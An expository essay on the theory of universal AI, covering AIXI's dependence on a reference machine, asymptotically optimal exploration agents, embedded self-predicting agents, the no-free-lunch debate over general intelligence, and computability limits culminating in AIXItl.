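The most direct response is to choose a natural universal machine and rule out contrived ones, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered a random process that moves from one universal machine to another and favors moves where the program translating between the two machines is short. Stable long-run probabilities for this process could have served as a neutral weighting of machines, but Müller proved that none exist.

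Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine would also involve a choice, since somebody has to pick that machine, and it wouldn't exclude every bad prior. The translator to a dogmatic machine has to describe the chosen policy, but it can still be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Most people would reject a language with built-in punishments for pressing B, but they would be relying on their own sense of what is plausible, because the formal results don't settle the question.

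Hibbard says that some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with much knowledge of it. He wouldn't recommend riding in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Elsewhere in the book, he suggests giving a learning agent a language with built-in functions for known physical, biological and social processes. Programs that call these functions are shorter, so the agent favours them. Applied to AIXI, this would turn its dependence on the choice of universal machine into an advantage, but only if its designers already know something about its environment.

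The alternative is to give AIXI the same data as its rival, so that it can learn what the rival already knows. A more general form of the self-optimisation theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* partly supports this. If a history produced by another policy contains enough exploration for some policy to act almost optimally in every environment of the class, then AIXI will also act almost optimally when it continues from that history.

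Shared data can also overturn a dogma. If AIXI's prior predicts punishment for pressing B, a record of someone pressing B and earning 0.9 refutes that prediction. But if the prior instead predicts punishment for any departure from a particular person's habits, and those habits are computable, that person's whole life history is consistent with the prediction. AIXI would then copy the person and do no better. The data help only if they include actions for which the prior predicts punishment.

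An agent can also collect such data itself by exploring more than AIXI does. When BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, expects to learn enough, it spends a while choosing the actions that give it the most information. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. If its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast, the average gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, whichever universal machine is used.

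Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again. If the drawn environment predicts too much reward, the agent earns less than predicted and lowers that environment's probability. If some environments predict too little, the agent can discover this when it draws a more accurate one and earns more than they predicted. Leike's thesis proves that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class.

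*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which learns the values of actions without building a model of the environment. AIQI eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best achievable value if its hypotheses include a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what is actually the case. The same paper proves a similar result for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

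These agents meet an objective standard that AIXI doesn't, but the standard permits some very bad behaviour. The gap at each step compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation, not from the start. An agent that falls into an inescapable pit where every action gives a reward of 0 has a gap of zero, because nobody could do better from there. A careful person who never approached the pit could collect far more reward. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

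The guarantees also put no useful bound on how long an agent takes to perform well. Leike's thesis gives no rates of convergence for general environments, so an asymptotically optimal agent could still do worse than a person for an entire human lifetime.

Stronger results are possible for a smaller class of environments, those in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. If the discounting also meets some minor conditions, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, meaning its average shortfall per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. The total shortfall may still grow, so this guarantee is weaker than a small, fixed bound on total loss.

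AIXI's method of planning also works in some restricted classes of environments. In one such class, each environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's planning horizon keeps growing, exploring everything takes up a shrinking share of it, and the agent learns to act optimally. If the horizon stays fixed, a dogmatic prior can still prevent this. Buddy environments don't belong to this class, because the agent can never leave the state where the reward is always 0.

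A restriction to recoverable environments suits many computer games, where a player who loses can start again. It is less suitable for driving or surgery, where prior knowledge matters more than a guarantee about what an agent will eventually learn.

### Does software have a level of intelligence of its own?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws from these results the more radical conclusion that any claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective. Descartes held that an immaterial mind controls a physical body, and Bennett thinks AI researchers make a similar mistake when they treat software as a mind that exists apart from hardware. What a program does depends on its interpreter. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the world in which the goals are pursued, performance depends on the combination f₃(f₂(f₁)).

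In Bennett's alternative, the agent is part of its environment, and there is no separate program to evaluate. A physical system can only distinguish and express a certain set of facts, which Bennett calls its vocabulary. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. The best policy is the "weakest" of those that fit the examples seen so far, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. Bennett measures intelligence by how efficiently a system generalises from examples, and derives an upper bound on intelligence from the weakest policy and the most useful vocabulary. No real system can reach this bound, because physical systems have finite vocabularies. Bennett infers that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than others have theorised.

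The argument goes further than the theorems it builds on. In AIXI's definition, the universal machine determines the weights of the hypotheses and is unrelated to the computer that might run the agent. Once we fix a programming language, a program specifies a policy, and any two computers that run it correctly will choose the same actions, though perhaps at different speeds. We can still compare that policy with a person's in a given environment. Leike and Hutter's results show that the comparison depends on how we weigh environments, as would a comparison between two robots or two people.

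Bennett's own bound also depends on a choice of weights, because the proof that the weakest policy is best assumes that all tasks in a given vocabulary are equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption on the grounds that the environment has no preference among goals. But people do have preferences, and someone who cares mainly about medicine and engineering has no reason to weight every possible task equally.

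### Why AIXI can't model itself

Bennett's objection to separating agents from their environments is easier to support in AIXI's case. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but no program can compute AIXI's actions, so an environment that contains AIXI is not among them. Neither is an environment that contains a second AIXI, so if two AIXIs played a game against each other, each would be outside the other's hypotheses.

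In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. The optimality results therefore don't cover a world that can damage the agent or rewrite its policy.

Making the agent computable doesn't remove the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its world must use models that fit within that world. A laptop, for example, can't store a complete description of a universe that includes the laptop. Such an agent also has to reason about itself as a physical system, with parts that can change or work against each other.

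The obvious fix is to let AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result "joint AIXI" and test it on a simple environment that returns each action to the agent as its percept. A person would notice this pattern within a few rounds, and AIXI's usual predictor would learn it too, since "repeat the action" is a short program.

Joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn that each percept will match the action. It treats actions as evidence about which program is generating the whole history, so a strange sequence of actions can shift weight towards the wrong programs. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some action sequences, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of the match. These sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

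The predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are, if we rescale its probabilities at every step to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

A more successful approach uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If AIXI's hypotheses include programs with access to this oracle, they can include AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate the resulting agent with guesses that improve over time. But the agent still has unlimited computation, so it isn't clear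 how it would reason about improving itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective oracles with agents that predict their own actions. Each agent holds beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it can consistently predict other agents that are also predicting it. Like AIXI, these agents give more weight to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents tend to expect others to think as they do.

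This can change what they choose. Suppose two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting earns more points whatever the copy does, and both end up with 1. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's, so it cooperates and gets 3.

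Self-prediction therefore removes one of AIXI's blind spots, but it doesn't produce an agent that is better than every other. The paper proves that its agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response according to its own beliefs, which still depend on a prior. Games between copies also make agents harder to compare. Strict dominance, average superiority and low regret all compare two policies in the same environment. If an agent's opponent is a copy of itself, replacing the agent also replaces its opponent, so the two policies never face the same environment.

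## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a superior general algorithm?

Every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, so if two policies differ, each does better than the other in some environment. This leaves open whether one does better on average. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, for a simpler kind of problem, no algorithm does better on average than random choice if every possible problem counts equally, because the wins and losses cancel exactly. The AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun have used these theorems to argue that general intelligence does not exist.

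### The theorem for search

The best-known version of the theorems is in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). In their setting, a searcher wants to find a good candidate in a finite set. An unknown function f gives each candidate a score, which the searcher can learn only by testing that candidate. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where the candidates are mixtures of chemicals, the score is the patient's chance of recovery, and each test is expensive.

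A search algorithm is a rule that picks the next untested candidate from the results so far. For any two algorithms A and B and any number of tests m, the theorem is:

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,A)=\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,B)$$

Φ is the measure of performance, and the sums run over every possible function. The result holds under four conditions:

- There are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible scores.
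- Testing the same candidate twice doesn't count as a new test.
- Performance depends only on the scores the algorithm finds, and not on how long it takes to choose.
- Every function has the same weight.

This result depends mainly on the last condition. If all functions are equally likely, the scores behave like separate rolls of a die, so the scores seen so far carry no information about the untested candidates. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that an algorithm designed to find low scores therefore does no better at finding them than one designed to find high scores.

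The theorem says that any two algorithms have the same total performance across all functions, but one may still lose narrowly on many functions and win by a lot on a few. Wolpert also mentions related fields, such as co-evolution, where one algorithm can have an advantage over another without any assumption about which problems are likely.

### An example with four functions

The smallest interesting case has two candidates, left and right, which can each score 0 or 1. This gives four possible functions and two search orders. The table shows how many tests each order needs to find each function's highest score.

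| Scores (left, right) | Left first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average with equal weights | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average with weights of 25%, 40%, 10% and 25% | 1.40 | 1.10 |

With equal weights, the two orders tie. If the higher score is on the right more often than on the left, starting on the right is better.

The two orders can still tie when the weights are unequal. If "0, 0" has 70% of the weight and the other three functions have 10% each, both orders take 1.1 tests on average. The orders only differ on "0, 1" and "1, 0", so only a difference between those two weights can break the tie. Igel and Toussaint (2004) generalised this in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. All algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if functions that contain the same scores in a different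 arrangement have equal weights.

That is a demanding condition. Suppose the candidates are points on a map and the scores are altitudes. For the tie to hold, the map of a real mountain must be no more likely than any shuffle of the same altitudes. Walking uphill is a good way to find the summit of a real mountain, but it doesn't help on a shuffled map.

A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to seven of ten yes-or-no questions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a general formula for the number of functions that fit the answers seen so far, which here is 2³, or eight. On each of the three remaining questions, four of these functions give "yes" and four give "no". If all eight are equally likely, every learner gets half the remaining answers right on average.

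Researchers often choose between learning methods by holding back some data and checking which method predicts it best. Wolpert concludes that, if all functions had equal weight, choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst would do just as well.

### The case against general intelligence

In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. One of his premises was that general intelligence doesn't exist, because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, such as those of being a human or an octopus, and doubted that a newborn human brain would survive for long in an octopus's body.

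LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds a similar view. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use the term for human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. His example was chess, which he thinks people play badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* reports these remarks. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he added two months later that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine problems they don't understand.

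LeCun also co-wrote the fullest version of the argument. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. They then restate the point in terms of energy. A system that concentrates finite energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task would approach zero.

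They propose a different goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They don't settle what makes a task useful. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the system acquires new skills, and they expect such systems to combine specialised parts.

This argument is partly right. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that any definition of a general learner assumes some distribution of tasks, openly or not. AIXI's rank likewise depends on how the score weights environments. But some weightings may be more reasonable than others, and the theorems show that algorithms tie only under some of them.

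### Are real problems a random draw?

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the real world is nothing like a uniform draw from all possible problems. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, we couldn't use a thousand heads in a row to predict the next flip, but nobody reasons this way about an actual coin.

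Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting flips. One is to assume from the start that heads has a probability of 73%, which is ideal if that happens to be true. Another is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this probability of landing heads:

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

When a coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule predicts nearly as well after a couple of hundred flips as a predictor with the 73% built in. It can also learn that a different coin lands heads only 7% of the time. But on the repeating pattern HTTHTT, it settles on a 1/3 probability of heads for every flip, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip almost perfectly. Solomonoff's predictor would be more general still, because it can learn any pattern that a short program generates.

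Each of these predictors does well in a wider range of orderly environments than the one before, and Yudkowsky thinks this makes it more general. The theorem still applies, so each must do worse in some other environments. For example, a predictor that always guesses whichever side has come up more often, and guesses heads when they are level, gets every flip wrong on the sequence THTHTH. Random guessing would get half of them right on average. A predictor that recognises alternation avoids this failure, but in exchange it does badly on sequences that keep establishing a pattern and then breaking it. People rarely encounter such sequences.

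Yudkowsky answers the octopus example in the same way. Humans have reached the Moon and octopuses have not. Human abilities work there, even though no human ancestor ever lived there, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. Human intelligence would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but so would everything else.

There is some direct evidence that real problems are orderly. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the correct answers in real data sets look like random draws. Random data almost never compresses, and the chance that some program shortens a random string by 100 bits or more is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image and tabular data sets, and saved far more space than chance could explain.

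They also found that one kind of learner can exploit the order in very different data. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into small images, then trained a network designed for computer vision on them. The network predicted well even though the images had no meaningful spatial structure. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences with longer descriptions, somewhat as Solomonoff's prior does. Even untrained language models with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

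These data sets aren't a fair sample of all problems, since researchers tend to publish data that contains a pattern. But this bias favors problems that people want to solve, and superiority on human tasks means doing better on those problems.

Wolpert, who never claimed that the real distribution of problems is uniform, makes the better objection that non-uniformity alone doesn't favour any particular algorithm. In the four-function example, moving the extra weight from "0, 1" to "1, 0" makes the other search order win. If we average over all possible distributions with equal weight, every algorithm ties again. Appealing to the universal prior assumes that simple functions are more likely, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't refute it.

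So the mathematics can't show that a learner which prefers simplicity will succeed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the same criticism of learning theory, which requires some preference among hypotheses but leaves people to choose it. The case for simplicity rests on its past success, and David Hume showed in the eighteenth century that using past success to predict future success is circular. This is a real gap in the foundations, but it doesn't show that humans can't be surpassed, because people rely on the past too. If the future stopped resembling the past, human intelligence would fail along with the machines.

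### How large is the free lunch?

Everitt and colleagues proved that under the universal distribution, which gives simpler functions more weight, some search algorithms do better than others whenever the set of candidates is large enough. For example, a function whose only 1 is at the first candidate is very easy to describe. If the 1 is at an arbitrary place among a million candidates, the description usually needs about 20 more bits to say where. These functions contain the same scores in different arrangements but have different weights, so search algorithms no longer all perform equally well on average.

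They also proved that the gain is limited. A combination lock with a million settings gives the same result for every wrong one. Functions like this, called needles in a haystack, are fairly simple, because the needle's position is enough to describe one. But they are hard to search, because a wrong guess gives no clue to where the needle is. If every setting is equally likely to be the right one, a child and a superintelligent program both need about 500,000 tries on average.

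The universal distribution gives these functions a share of the weight that doesn't shrink to zero as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the share is 1%. Every algorithm needs at least 5,000 tests on average with a million candidates, and at least 10,000 with two million. Random search might need 500,000 tests in the first case and a million in the second. A clever algorithm could be up to 100 times faster in both cases, but its advantage can't keep growing with the size of the problem.

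The limit is weak in practice, because the true share may be tiny. For a search algorithm with a 100-bit description, the constant in one of the proofs is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which would permit an enormous advantage over random search. Everitt and colleagues caution against reading too much into the limit. It does show, however, that simplicity helps less with search than with prediction. Some simple problems are hard for every algorithm, and a superintelligent program would have no special advantage on them.

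### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun's podcast remarks by accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", because their architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

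Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They think humans have neither. They argue that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions.

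Hassabis's test is too easy to pass. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is also a universal machine, so it can run any program, but it may not be able to find the right one. A system's intelligence depends largely on how well it finds good programs within realistic limits, and universality doesn't guarantee that it will find any.

The fraction of possible functions a system can handle is no better as a test, because no system can pass it. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every combination of 20 binary facts, and fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these functions has a program shorter than a million bits. A system that had mastered every task anyone has cared about would still handle only an infinitesimal fraction of them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to have evolved. The size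 of the space would matter if problems were drawn from it at random and had nothing in common, but neither is true.

The dispute also has little bearing on whether a program could surpass people. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to humans too, so when all problems are weighted equally, a person or a chimpanzee performs only as well as random search. The theorem therefore gives no more reason to doubt that a program could outperform humans than to doubt that humans outperform chimpanzees.

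If LeCun is right that humans are specialised, there is more room for machines to surpass them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and that writing a much stronger program is not particularly difficult. The system they want to build would learn to exceed humans at every human task. Many people would call that a superintelligence, even if LeCun would not call it general.

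### Breadth against depth

The argument about finite energy is separate from the theorem, which limits no resource except the number of tests. The theorem also implies that a specialist does no better than a generalist when all functions have equal weight. Whether a system that learns more tasks must do each one less well depends on how real systems learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that specialisation improves performance. When tasks compete for a network's capacity, training it on all of them can make it worse at some, an effect called negative transfer. Some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network, which suggests that sharing every part across all inputs has drawbacks. AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins with a design and training data specific to that problem. They conclude that an AI asked both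 to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would probably do worse than a specialist at each.

They also acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. This undermines the claim that a fixed budget has to be divided among tasks, since learning arithmetic helps with both accounting and engineering. AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can do very well, but not that it would outperform a generalist with the same resources and data.

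Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence that a system can handle a wider range of problems with little loss of accuracy. They combined a small image-recognition network, which did well on small data sets, with a large one that did well on big data sets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the better network in both cases. They also calculated how well test results would predict performance on new data if 100 million models were tested on the same 20,000 examples and the best one was chosen. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate in the test. A general system could therefore pick a suitable specialist without needing much data, although they admit that testing so many models would be impractical.

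A superintelligent program has to outperform people, not every specialised program of the same size, so even a steep trade-off between generality and performance wouldn't rule one out. Suppose a machine has 100 times as much of some useful resource as a person and divides it equally among 20 tasks. It can use five times as much on each task as a person who devotes everything to one. It would lose to a machine that devoted the same total to a single task, but it could still beat every human specialist. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues more broadly that many trade-offs in human thinking come from the constraints on evolved brains and don't apply to artificial systems.

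A single program can also contain many specialists and a routine that decides which one to use. Its length would be roughly the sum of their lengths. Algorithms have no maximum length, so a trade-off between breadth and depth can make such a program hard to build, store or run, but it can't prevent the program from existing.

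## How close can a computable program come to the ideal?

Neither AIXI nor Solomonoff's predictor is an algorithm, because their calculations never finish. No program can keep all the guarantees of these ideals. Some programs can still perform as well as any rival in a very large class, but they need more computing resources than any computer could provide.

### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

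In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of inductive reasoning. Putnam used a diagonal argument, which constructs something that differs from a given list or rule at every step. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct an endless sequence by running the program at each step and making the next bit the opposite of its prediction.

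Suppose a predictor looks at the latest bit, finds the previous time that bit appeared, and predicts whatever followed it then. If there is no previous time, it predicts 0. This predictor soon masters constant sequences and alternating ones, but it gets every bit of the following sequence wrong:

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
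| 1101 | 0 | 1 |
| 11011 | 1 | 0 |
| 110110 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101100 | 0 | 1 |

Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and reversing each prediction. The same method produces the alternating coin flips that defeat a majority guesser.

Predictors that give probabilities have the same weakness. At each step, we choose a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Statisticians often score such predictors by log loss, which is zero for a bit given probability 1, one for a bit given probability 1/2, and higher for anything less likely. The predictor loses at least one unit per step on this diagonal sequence, while a program written for the sequence loses nothing, so the gap between them grows without limit.

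### Why approximations lose the guarantee

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reads Putnam's argument as showing that two reasonable requirements conflict. A universal predictor should do well wherever any computable predictor does, and it should itself be computable.

A weighted mixture of all computable predictors meets the first requirement. If a predictor has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 20 bits on any sequence, computable or not. This is a very strong form of low regret. But the mixture isn't computable. Computing it would require a list of exactly those programs that always give an answer, and no program can produce that list.

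Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, allows programs that may stop producing output. A program can list all of these and approach the mixture's probability for any string from below, by running more and more of them and adding up the weights of those that print the string.

But predicting the next bit requires dividing one such probability by another. Both estimates rise as the calculation continues, so their ratio can move up or down, and we can't tell how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that no program can approach these predictions from below. If we weaken the requirement again, so that the estimates need only converge, a version of Putnam's original argument applies to that larger class. Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method can exist.

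We can approximate the ideal, as people usually reply, but anyone who needs a prediction today has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and some computable sequence defeats it. Sterkenburg adds that calling a method an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor conveys very little, because for any computable method, even one that always predicts 0, we can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make it count as an approximation.

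The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that two defences of Solomonoff's predictor are incompatible. The first is that although the predictor depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, the choice stops mattering in the long run. The second is that although the predictor is uncomputable, it can be approximated. These defences conflict because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

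The diagonal argument is less damaging if we only care about particular rivals. A mixture of finitely many computable predictors is itself computable. If it gives 1,000 rivals equal weight, its total log loss on any sequence is at most 10 bits more than the best rival's. The diagonal argument also applies to the rivals, so if a person's predictions are computable, some computable sequence defeats them at every step.

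### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

No program can learn every computable sequence, so Legg (2006) asks in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a simple program could learn all the fairly simple ones. Here, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

A simple program can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. But suppose a predictor learns every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate. Its diagonal sequence can't be among them, so that sequence has a complexity of more than 1,000 bits. A program for the diagonal sequence can consist of the predictor plus a few instructions for reversing its answers, so the predictor must also have a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits or more.

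Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. It stores one number, the count of programs up to 1,000 bits that produce output forever, in about 1,021 bits. To make a prediction, it runs all the programs up to 1,000 bits until that many have produced enough output, then predicts the next output of the first one that agrees with the data. The number is hard to obtain because no general method can determine which programs run forever.

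Mathematicians can't find the most powerful predictors by proof, either. A program could go through all the proofs in some formal system until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a complexity of n bits, and then output that predictor. This program would be short, because the only part that grows with n is the number n itself. The program would therefore be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor this powerful must have a complexity of about n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, and concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict those rewards.

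Another of Legg's results makes these limits much less important in practice. The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are also practically impossible to compute. One short program learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far.

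A limit of 2ⁿ steps for the nth bit covers any sequence that a real computer could keep generating, since it allows about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth bit alone. The predictor itself needs far more than 2ⁿ steps per prediction. After 100 bits, it needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. Its diagonal sequence is therefore outside the class it has to learn, so the diagonal argument doesn't rule it out. A short program can be almost universal, but only if it can run for an absurdly long time.

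### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are further from being computable than others. No program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, but we can make a series of guesses that is eventually right. We guess "no" while the program runs and change the guess to "yes" if it stops, though we can't in general know whether a "no" is final. Computer scientists call a function limit computable if a program can produce guesses that settle on the right value.

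Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

AIXI is provably not computable, whichever universal machine it uses. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then run an environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows this policy, and 1 at every step after the first deviation. Say that AIXI gives this environment an initial weight of one in a million. As the zeros accumulate, the value AIXI expects from continuing eventually falls below one in a million. The expected value of deviating stays at least one in a million, because the zeros are consistent with this environment, which would give the maximum reward from then on. AIXI would therefore deviate from the program's policy, which contradicts the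 assumption that the program computes AIXI's policy.

Exact ties cause a separate difficulty. A program that calculates the values of two actions to more and more decimal places can never confirm that the values are equal. Even an agent that knows its environment has this problem, but its policy becomes computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

Allowing a small margin of error also makes AIXI easier to compute, but by less. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, show that a version of AIXI that always stays within a chosen margin of the best value is limit computable. It isn't always computable, because they construct a universal machine on which any agent that stays within 1/9 of the best value would have to determine which programs stop.

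The result also depends on how AIXI counts rewards. Hutter's original formula for an unlimited lifetime counts only the rewards in futures that never end. It therefore favours an action that gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever over one that gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. On some machines, this formula also prevents any program from approaching even a near-optimal AIXI through a series of guesses. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by counting every reward the agent receives.

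### Matching AIXI's score with a table

These results concern agents that must choose well after every possible history. The Legg-Hutter score sets a weaker requirement, because it measures expected reward from the start of the interaction. Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score when rewards are discounted.

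The program stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and does anything afterwards. If k is large enough, discounting ensures that later rewards have little effect on the score. For example, if each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, the rewards after step 459 make up less than 1% of the total weight. A table covering 459 steps therefore brings the program within 0.01 of AIXI's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

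The table needs an entry for every series of percepts the agent might receive. With four possible percepts per step, that is about 10²⁷⁶ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. There is also no general method for working out the entries. But the table is finite, so a program containing it exists in algorithm space.

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, a lookup table can match it exactly, since nothing after the last step matters. There is a program that acts just like an AIXI with a lifetime of 1,000 steps, and another for 1,001 steps. But no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

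Uncomputable agents therefore have no important advantage in the score they can reach, because any agent that scores even slightly lower than AIXI also scores lower than some program. This holds for every choice of universal machine, although the program may differ from one machine to another. Leike and Hutter's proof does not help us find the program.

### AIXItl: the best program within fixed limits

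Hutter designed AIXItl to avoid this problem. It is an explicit algorithm whose instructions contain no uncomputable numbers. The letters t and l stand for limits on the running time and length of the programs it considers.

At every step, each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. A program that always output the maximum estimate would always be chosen, so AIXItl admits only programs whose estimates provably never exceed the program's true value under AIXI's universal prior.

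That value is uncomputable, but a program can prove a lower bound on it. The program can simulate some of the possible environments for a limited time and add up the weighted rewards it would earn in them. Whatever it leaves out can only increase the total, because rewards are never negative. With more time, the bound can come arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

AIXItl works as follows:

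1. It generates every string of bits up to a chosen length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
3. At every step, it runs each of these programs on the whole history so far. If a program hasn't answered after t units of time, its claim counts as zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept, and returns to step 3.

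Hutter's theorem about AIXItl covers every program that meets both limits and has a short enough proof. After any history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any such program. Writing P for the maximum length of a proof, the costs grow in proportion to:

$$\text{set-up: } P^2\cdot 2^{P}\qquad\qquad \text{each step: } t\cdot 2^{l}$$

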